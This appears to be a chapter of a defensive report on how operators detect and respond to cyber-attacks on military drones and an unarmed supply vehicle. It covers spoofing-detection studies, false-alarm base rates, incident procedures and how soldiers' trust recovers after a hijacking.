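False satellite signals can move a drone's position on the operator's map, but they don't change its camera view. Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018), in *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*, tested whether people could use this difference to detect spoofing. Each of 36 participants supervised three simulated drones in one 18-minute session and six in another. They also had to count road junctions and steer the drones around danger areas. Occasionally a message warned that a drone might be under attack, and the participant could compare its camera view with the map.

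In 65% of the sessions, participants judged more than 80% of the warnings correctly. Overall, they recognised 78% of real attacks and 84% of false alarms, without any prior formal training in detecting attacks.

Zhu and colleagues also report that 17% of participants lost at least one drone because of wrong judgements. But they count 12 such people, which is a third of the 36 participants. Twelve is 17% of the 72 sessions, so the percentage probably refers to sessions, and an operator's risk of losing a drone looks about twice as high as the reported 17%.

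The task was easier than a real attack because the hacked drones turned by at least 30 degrees, a warning followed within 20 seconds, and about half of the warnings were real. The experiment therefore tested whether people can check a warning, not whether they can notice an attack without one. Participants who spent longer on their checks got fewer right, but this doesn't mean that operators should hurry, because difficult cases probably take longer.

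Doubling the number of drones had no measurable effect on detection, but average damage from danger areas rose from 9.6 to 31.4 on the experiment's scale. An operator who supervises several supply vehicles might likewise keep up with the alarms and neglect the driving.

An attacker can avoid sharp turns and instead divert a drone through a series of small deviations, which can escape automatic detectors, according to Elfar and colleagues in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*. They propose software that plans a route past places where a check is likely to succeed and tells the operator when to look, within a limit on workload. In 641 location checks, apparently from the same experiment, people made errors in 15.0% of those based on road patterns, 19.3% of those based on landmarks and 20.4% of those based on terrain. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*,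 Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) found two main ways of checking, with no significant difference in accuracy, so an army may not need to impose a single method.

The supply vehicle's camera is close to the ground and can't see road patterns from above, so its checks should take place at a bridge, a junction or another spot that looks like nowhere else on the route.

### Pilots who blamed the instruments

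People do much worse when nothing warns them. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), 30 student pilots flew three scenarios with false navigation data and no alarms. They took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. Beginners took 52 seconds, while those with a commercial licence or instructor rating took 42.

All 30 pilots seem to have first assumed that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. In the theory's terms, they were uncertain and looking for explanations, but they did not consider that an enemy might be responsible. Experience made them faster, but not much better at identifying the cause. The more experienced pilots were more likely to radio someone when they were unsure, which may be the most useful habit for an army to copy.

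The pilots spent about 71% of their viewing time on the main flight display and a few related readings. In the first scenario, a map on a second screen showed the aircraft's true path because the researchers could not falsify the map. A pilot who compared the two screens could have seen the deviation.

The study was small, and one observer timed the pilots' eye movements with a stopwatch. Two scenarios also falsified airspeed, which aircraft normally measure from air pressure rather than satellite signals, so those scenarios were closer to a compromised display than to satellite spoofing. The 46.7 seconds is therefore only a rough guide to either kind of attack.

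### Following and rejecting a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automation. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no warning came. The officers who relied on Sentinel when it gave no warning made errors of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

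*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that case and measures both tendencies in 236 West Point cadets, tested in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then usually gave a recommendation, which could be wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

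On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These rates include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% and 18%. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't confirm this, especially because the surveys took place three years apart.

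Cadets and the public rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate (44.4% and 45.1%). Both figures may be too high. The cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice, so it may include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

The experiment did not test hacking or errors of omission, so it does not show that cadets would notice a compromised system. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had extensive training and testing (8.5% against 4.6%). Trusting a well-tested aid more is normally sensible, but it could mislead operators if an enemy compromised the aid after testing, because the aid would still have its good test record.

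### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that enemies attack 1% of missions. A detector catches 90% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean missions. Out of 10,000 missions:

- enemies attack 100, and the detector raises 90 real alarms;
- the other 9,900 are clean, and the detector raises 495 false alarms.

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. In general, if *a* is the share of missions attacked, *d* the share of attacks detected and *f* the false-alarm rate on clean missions, the share of alarms that are real is

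*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on how often enemies attack, which the supplier doesn't know. For the same detector:

| Missions attacked | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

At a 1% attack rate, an operator who makes two trips a day would see an alarm every eight or nine days and a real one about every eight weeks. The operator might understandably stop taking alarms seriously after the fifth false one.

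A better detector helps, but buyers need to know what period its false-positive rate covers. Mobility Engineering's *New Cyber Algorithm Shuts Down Malicious Robotic Attacks* reports a test on a replica of a US Army ground vehicle, in which an algorithm prevented attacks 99% of the time with a false-positive rate below 2%. Suppose 1% of missions were attacked. If a 2% false-positive rate applied to whole missions, about a third of alarms would be real. If it applied to each minute of a 20-minute mission, and the minutes were independent, about a third of missions without an attack would set off an alarm, and only about 3% of alarms would be real.

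Operators can also learn from the absence of an alarm. In the first example, only 10 of the 9,415 missions without an alarm involved an attack, or about 1 in 940. That low rate is reassuring only if the enemy uses attacks that the detector can catch, and an enemy who has studied the detector will choose one that it misses.

An operator's own check can further separate real alarms from false ones. If operators did as well as the participants in the Duke experiment, and their mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, they would confirm about 70 of the 90 real alarms and 79 of the 495 false ones. About 47% of the confirmed alarms would then be real, compared with 4.5% of the dismissed ones.

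In the earlier example, stopping the unarmed vehicle did more good than harm if more than 1 alarm in 40 came from a real hijacking. Many attacks would only delay the vehicle, so suppose that one attack in ten is a hijacking.

| What the operator knows | Alarms that are hijackings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm alone | 1.5% | keep moving, with restrictions |
| The check confirms it | 4.7% | stop |
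| The check finds nothing | 0.5% | keep moving, with restrictions |

If enemies attacked 10% of missions, 6.7% of alarms would come from hijackings, which is enough that the vehicle should stop at once, before anyone checks the alarm. Headquarters therefore has to tell operators when attacks become more common. But if the extra attacks are only faked alarms, stopping each time would give the enemy what it wants.

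### A procedure for the supply vehicle

The unarmed vehicle should slow to 3 kilometres an hour by itself at any alarm. The operator then has 30 seconds to run checks, during which the vehicle travels 25 metres. If it is heading towards people, the nearest soldier should stop it and leave the checks until afterwards.

1. **Cross-check.** Compare the reported position with something the attacker would have to falsify separately. Ideally, a soldier beside the vehicle says what is there. The next best check is the camera view against a paper map. Another window on the same control unit is a poor check, because an intruder may control that too. In a scenario designed by Kim and colleagues, a hidden program changes a drone's route while another attack makes the pilot's display hide the change.
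2. **Restrict.** If the check finds nothing wrong, keep the speed low, stop using the suspect sensor and refuse route changes until the next planned halt. About one dismissed alarm in 22 would still be a real attack of some kind.
3. **Stop.** Send the stop command if the position is wrong, the vehicle ignores an order or 30 seconds pass without a clear answer. If it keeps moving, a soldier pulls the emergency cord. Everyone else stays at least ten metres away.
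4. **Report.** Tell headquarters the time, the place, what the alarm indicated and what the vehicle did. Leave its software and logs alone for the technical team. Headquarters warns other units with the same software and asks whether they have seen anything similar. Operators should report false alarms as well, since otherwise nobody can work out what share of alarms is real.

How to resume the mission depends on the cause. Kim and colleagues list remedies for a drone, including restoring the original route, steering by hand, replacing the navigation module and sending another aircraft. If someone has spoofed the supply vehicle's satellite signals, the operator can switch off the receiver and drive by camera. If an intruder may have changed the software, remote remedies are unreliable because that software has to carry them out. The vehicle should stay where it is until a mechanic reloads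 the software.

Casualty evacuation needs an exception to the stop rule. The medic is already steering with a wired handset and should keep going if the vehicle still responds to it, because stopping under fire could kill the patient. At headquarters, "stop" means withholding the planning aid's latest route. An officer can confirm the reports used to plan the route by voice with the units that supposedly sent them.

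### What displays and training must provide

Horowitz's article for AFCEA also describes tabletop exercises with serving military drone pilots at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The pilots found attack detection useful but did not always react as the designers expected. One would have ended the mission even after the system had dealt with the attack, because more attacks might follow. Another wanted to be able to call a cybersecurity expert. A third worried that an enemy might attack the detector itself and trick the pilot into a harmful decision.

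To protect the detector itself from intruders, Sentinel's designers had its prototype run three versions of the software, each on a board from a different manufacturer with a different operating system. The prototype compared their results and switched control between them every few seconds. An intruder would find it hard to corrupt all three versions, but a false sensor reading could mislead them together.

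The vehicle's display should therefore show more than a red light:

- which readings disagree, for example that the satellite position is 40 metres left of the position calculated from the wheels;
- the camera view beside the map, with the next landmark marked;
- what the vehicle has already done by itself, such as slowing down;
- the available remedies, how long each should take and how uncertain that estimate is;
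- whether the detector is working, because a broken one is as silent as one that has found nothing.

Training should start by teaching operators that an enemy can be the cause when a system behaves oddly. Durieux and colleagues recommend teaching pilots about spoofing and navigation without satellites. Alshammari (2019), in *Trust and Suspicion as a Function of Cyber Security*, concludes that Air Force operators need training in detecting and responding to attacks. SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends simulations that teach operators to stay suspicious when no alert has sounded and not to follow a system's recommendations blindly. Since suspicion seems to fade, a few fixed checks on each trip are probably more dependable than an order to stay alert all day.

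Trainers have to decide how often practice missions should contain an attack. If half of them do, operators learn to expect that alarms are usually real, but if only 1% do, an operator could practise for weeks without seeing an attack. A sensible compromise is to teach the checks with frequent attacks, explain the real rate and then add an occasional harmless drill to routine trips. Some drills should have no alarm, because Gay's officers had most trouble without one. The platoon should practise too, since a soldier beside the vehicle may be the best check the operator has.

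### Attacks that are too fast for a person

The student pilots took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond. In that time, the unarmed vehicle would travel 78 metres at 6 kilometres an hour, or 39 metres at 3 kilometres an hour. Either distance is far enough to reach a ditch or run into someone lying on the track, so the speed limit and the cord matter more than the operator's skill.

A machine gun that fires 600 rounds a minute could fire about 467 rounds in the same time. Even in the earlier example, where the operator let go of the switch after a second and a half and the lock took another half second, the gun fired 20 rounds. On the armed version, an alarm should lock the gun automatically. After checking the vehicle, two of the people in charge should decide together whether to unlock the gun. An enemy can still use false alarms to keep it locked, but that is safer than leaving it live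 while the operator studies a map.

Under the division of responsibility described earlier, an operator is responsible for failing to stop a vehicle only if they had a fair chance to notice and act. They have no such chance when a hijacker fires within a second or a program secretly copies the platoon's route. If the staff learn before the vehicle leaves that the route was copied, they can choose another.

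## Trust after an attack

After a technical team recovers a hijacked supply vehicle, the platoon still needs supplies, and someone has to decide whether soldiers should walk beside that vehicle again. AUSA reported Perconti's prediction that soldiers would turn such systems off. The experiments closest to this situation put civilians in simulated cars and mostly asked for their opinions a few minutes later.

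### Whether passengers would ride again

UNSW's *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles* claims that if self-driving cars were hacked today, most of the people tested in Britain and Japan would never get in one again. It also mentions "emerging evidence from Australia", but names no Australian paper. In the same article, Phil Morgan, the Cardiff University psychologist who led the research, says only that "a lot of people" probably wouldn't ride again.

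*Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) describes three online experiments, one with 163 people in Britain and two with 155 people each in Britain and Japan. Participants watched an animated journey in a self-driving car that sometimes overtook a bus and sometimes waited behind it. At the end, the dashboard malfunctioned, a warning beeped and the researchers told participants this was a cyber-attack. Participants then read how the company had responded.

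In the first experiment, trust in the car fell from 80 to 34 on a scale of 0 to 100, and trust in the company from 70 to 33. In the other two, trust in the car fell from 76 to 32 in Britain and from 66 to 36 in Japan.

These are large drops, but no question covered whether participants would ever ride again. The closest one was how likely they were to use self-driving cars in general, on a scale from "would not use" to "would use all the time". In the first experiment, the average answer fell only from 50 to 43.

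An average doesn't give the share of people who refuse, but it does limit it. If a share *p* answers zero, the others must score higher to produce the same mean *M*, so the standard deviation must be at least

*M* × √(*p*/(1 − *p*))

Given the reported mean of 42.6 and standard deviation of 32.5, at most 37% of participants in that experiment could have chosen "would not use", although some who gave a very low number may have meant much the same.

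The experiments also had no group whose car broke down for an ordinary reason, so they can't show whether an attack damages trust more than a fault does.

### A wrong turn and a ransom demand

For *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions* (2026), Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues put 50 participants in the passenger seat of a driving simulator with a full car body. Each participant took three robot-taxi rides through a virtual Coventry, in varying order. One ride was normal. In the "passive" attack, the car changed its route without notifying the passenger. In the "active" attack, the passenger's tablet froze and showed a message demanding payment to resume the trip.

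After each ride, participants answered questions on scales of 1 to 5. Alam and colleagues report no effect sizes, so those in the last two columns are calculated from their means and standard deviations. Each is the change from the normal ride divided by the typical spread of the answers. Values above 0.8 are commonly considered large.

| Measure | Normal ride | Changed route | Ransom demand | Effect of changed route | Effect of ransom demand |
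|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Confidence in privacy | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Intention to use | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Trust fell almost as much after an unexplained wrong turn as after an open ransom demand, and the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps much of the loss came from the car doing something unexpected, whatever the cause. A fourth ride with an ordinary navigation fault could have tested this.

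In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) compared how 38 drivers in a simulator responded to a ransomware message and to a silent failure in which the turn signals disappeared from the displays. Drivers took back control more often after the ransomware message. However, they steered worse than the automation had, so a soldier who switches to manual driving out of distrust may not be any safer.

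*Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* covers the same two failures and the same number of drivers. It reports that trust fell further after the ransomware attack, and some scores were so low that the attack may have caused active distrust.

It is less clear whether trust recovers. *How Can I Trust You?* reports that drivers' trust and reliance dropped immediately after an ordinary automation failure but fully recovered. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cite a 2024 simulator study in which trust recovered only partly after a cyber-attack, even when the car was driving without errors again. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a firm comparison. Lim, Xu and Rajivan are working on a way to track recovery without questionnaires. They filmed 40 drivers over three drives, one of which included simulated attacks, and treated posture,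 foot position and use of the controls as signs of trust.

### Incompetence or betrayal

A soldier might forgive a vehicle that gets lost more readily than one that leads the platoon to the enemy. In *The Effect of Perceived Benevolence on Trust in Automation*, Clark (2018) distinguishes competence errors, in which someone lets another person down through ignorance or miscalculation, from integrity violations, in which they do it on purpose to gain something else. In the slides, Clark contrasts a colleague who forgets to credit your work with one who deliberately takes it. Clark pointed out that hackers could make a machine appear to commit an integrity violation, although researchers had assumed that machines could commit only competence errors.

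In Clark's 2018 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Integrity-Based Trust Violations Within Human-Machine Teaming*, people did search and investment tasks with an automated teammate that committed one kind of breach or the other. They reported significantly less trust after an integrity violation. Their reported trust also matched how much they invested in the teammate better than how often they relied on it. For the platoon, this suggests watching what soldiers are willing to load on the vehicle, because a soldier who trusts it with spare water but never with the only water doesn't really trust it again.

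The evidence is mixed. In a trust game with human and machine partners, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues found that failures of ability had the largest effect. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, trust in an AI teammate that had acted unethically returned to its first-mission level by the third mission.

The kind of breach also affects how well an explanation restores trust. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated military mission in which a human or robotic partner led participants into a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation restored participants' belief in the partner's ability, goodwill and principles. The second restored only their belief in its ability.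 It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot.

When a vehicle is hijacked, the breach of trust resembles both a mistake and a betrayal. The vehicle has no intentions of its own, and the engineers who left the flaw in its software probably just made a mistake. But the soldier beside it sees it working smoothly against the platoon because somebody wants it to, which is closer to betrayal. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that most research on trust in teams and machines assumes a shared goal, an assumption that no longer holds after a hijacking.

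A hacked vehicle can be as trustworthy as it was before the attack once mechanics have removed the altered software and closed the way in. In this respect it differs from a traitor, who returns to the unit with the same motives that led to the betrayal. But even a good repair is less final than replacing a worn part, because the enemy will look for another way in.

A supplier that knew about the flaw and hid it has committed an integrity violation of its own, which repairing the vehicle does not address.

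### Whether distrust spreads

After an attack on one of its three vehicles, a platoon may refuse to use the other two. Researchers call this the pull-down effect or contagion, the term used in Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*. The most relevant test is *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* by Lyons, Mator and colleagues, which Dolan (2024) summarises in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*.

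Thirteen experienced fighter pilots flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator. In each, they monitored four drones, reported odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. In four scenarios, one drone made errors. The pilots did not trust the other three significantly less because of it, although the unreliable drone added to their workload. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no difference.

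Lyons warned that the sample was small. In a simple paired comparison of 13 people, an effect of 0.6 standard deviations would reach significance only about half the time, so the pilots' distrust could have spread somewhat without the experiment detecting it.

More importantly, nobody had attacked these drones. One drone made mistakes and the others worked, so the pilots were right to treat them separately. If an enemy gets into one of four drones that run the same software, a pilot who still trusts the other three is making a mistake. After an attack, distrust should spread to every machine that shares the weakness and no further:

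| What investigators find | Vehicles to distrust |
|---|---|
| A stolen tablet, with separate keys for each vehicle | those whose keys were on the tablet |
| Altered software from a mechanic's laptop | every vehicle that laptop has serviced |
| A flaw in the radio software | every vehicle with that version |
| A malicious update with a valid signature | every vehicle that received it, and all later updates signed with that key |
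| False satellite signals | any vehicle that relies on satellite navigation in the area |
| No cause yet | every vehicle of the type |

In Marcinkiewicz and colleagues' first experiment, members of the public lost more than half their trust in the attacked car, but their trust in self-driving cars in general rose slightly, from 37 to 41. This general trust depended on how the company behaved, averaging 47 among people who had read about a good response and 35 among those who had read about a bad one. In the two later experiments, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but a bad response again made people less willing to use any self-driving car. How an army handles an attack on one vehicle may therefore affect whether soldiers accept the next type it buys.

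### Soldiers without another taxi

Unlike a taxi passenger, a soldier may be under orders to use the vehicle, or may have no other way to get a wounded friend to a doctor, so civilian figures on intention to use are a poor guide to what a platoon would do. Ukrainian units kept flying Chinese drones they had reason to suspect, because having no drones was worse.

The drops in trust and perceived safety probably carry over better to soldiers, since they don't depend on having a choice, but their size may differ. The ransomware attack in the simulator was meant to extort money, whereas a hijacker wants to kill the soldier, which should make distrust stronger. On the other hand, soldiers know from experience how dangerous it is to carry supplies on foot. The taxi passengers were also unusually well educated, with 80% holding a master's degree or a doctorate.

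An army therefore shouldn't treat continued use as proof that trust has returned. Soldiers under orders may send the vehicle out but follow it at fifty metres, load it only with things they can do without, and drive it by hand whenever nobody is checking. These precautions take time and attention. A commander can compare loads, following distances and manual driving before and after the attack, and let soldiers give their reasons anonymously.

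### Six steps before the vehicle returns

1. Isolate the vehicle. The mechanic disconnects its antennas, and headquarters cancels its keys and those of the control unit. Nobody updates other vehicles of the type until the technical team knows how the attacker got in. On the armed version, someone unloads the gun before any other work starts. If the enemy is about to capture the vehicle, the platoon destroys its computers.
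2. Preserve the evidence. Switching a computer off erases its working memory, and reloading the software can erase the rest, so the team should copy both first. A platoon that needs the vehicle the same night can fit a spare computer and send the old one away for study, but the spare has the same flaw.
3. Inform the users. This includes the soldiers beside the vehicle, the mechanics and every unit with the same type, not only the operator who saw the attack.
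4. Repair it. A clean copy of the software removes the intruder but not the way in. The supplier has to fix the flaw, and the army has to replace every key the intruder could have read.
5. Retest it. People who did not write the fix repeat the original attack and try variations, and nobody should accept the repair on the supplier's word.
6. Return it in a limited role. It could first carry spare supplies by day, with the operator in sight and nobody within ten metres. Casualty evacuation should come last. The armed version needs a new approval before anyone loads the gun.

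The limits should depend on what the investigators and testers find rather than on how many trips have passed without incident. If the enemy can still hijack the vehicle on 1 trip in 20, 20 trips in a row have a 36% chance of going well. An enemy who has noticed the investigation may also wait until it is over before attacking again.

### Reassurance without repair

In Marcinkiewicz and colleagues' experiments, the company's good response was to state that it had carried out its continuity plan, isolated the incident, reported it to the authorities, and promptly informed customers and offered compensation. It did not say that it had fixed the weakness. Even so, in the first experiment, people who read this response rated their trust in the car at 44 on average, compared with 25 for those who read about a bad response. Average trust in the company was 48 after the good response and 18 after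 the bad one.

The car was the same in both groups. Some readers may have assumed that a company with a recovery plan would also repair its cars. That assumption is reasonable, but a buyer needs to check it. The experiment changed all four statements together, so it can't show which mattered most.

The supply vehicle shows the harm such trust could cause. In the earlier example, carrying supplies on foot caused 3 casualties per 100 trips, while using the vehicle caused 1, plus 2 more for each hijacking. Suppose an enemy with a working exploit hijacks 5 trips in 100, and a successful repair reduces this to 1 trip in 200.

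| Choice after the attack | Casualties per 100 trips |
|---|---|
| Carry supplies on foot | 3 |
| Use the vehicle after reassurance but no repair | 11 |
| Use the vehicle after a successful repair | 2 |

A speech that convinced the platoon to trust the vehicle would thus cause 8 more casualties than leaving the soldiers suspicious. If the soldiers' trust rises while the vehicle stays the same, that trust is badly calibrated, even if everything in the speech is true.

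On these figures, the investigators would also need to be more than about 89% sure that they had found and closed the right weakness. If *c* is the chance that they did, the expected number of casualties is 2*c* + 11(1 − *c*), which is below 3 only if *c* is greater than 8/9. A team that thinks it has probably found the cause should keep looking, or limit the vehicle to trips on which a hijacking couldn't hurt anyone.

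### What to tell the troops

There are good reasons for some secrecy after an attack. The enemy may not know whether the attack worked. A spoofing crew three kilometres away can't see that a vehicle has gone into a ditch, but a careless radio message could confirm that the attack worked. If someone has broken into the planning aid, investigators may want to keep the discovery secret so they can watch the intruder for a while before shutting them out.

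Staying silent leads to more casualties, though. Suppose 50 units use the same software and each makes two trips a day, 100 trips in total. On the figures above, there would be 11 casualties on a day when headquarters warns nobody. If headquarters instead grounded every vehicle without giving a reason, there would be 3, and the enemy would learn much less than from a full explanation.

As with the evidence file, headquarters can share the consequences of an attack and protect the method.

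| Information | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which vehicles to stop using, and how far away to stay | everyone near a vehicle of the type | at once |
| The suspected cause and how uncertain it is | commanders, operators and mechanics | as soon as there is one |
| How the attacker got in and how the team noticed | the technical team and the engineers who write the fix | when they need it, under protection |
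| What was repaired, who tested it and what risk remains | every user | before the vehicle returns |

Anything withheld should also have a review date, because an office embarrassed by a flaw can easily call it too sensitive to discuss. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cite research on data breaches in which late disclosure caused a bigger immediate loss of trust and left fewer chances to repair it.

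Armies can do part of this work before an attack. In the UNSW article, Morgan complains that carmakers tell passengers to type in a destination and expect everything to be fine, while airlines brief passengers on emergencies that will probably never happen. On its first day with the vehicle, a platoon could learn who would decide whether to return it to service after an attack and what evidence they would need.

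After an attack, the most tempting lie is that the vehicle malfunctioned. If soldiers react like the participants in Kox and colleagues' experiment, the lie would work well, because an honest mistake is easier to forgive than a deliberate act. But the next time the vehicle turns towards a ditch, soldiers who believed the lie will look for a fault such as a loose wire when they should be checking the vehicle's position and pulling the cord. If they later learn the truth, they will also have a reason to distrust their own headquarters.
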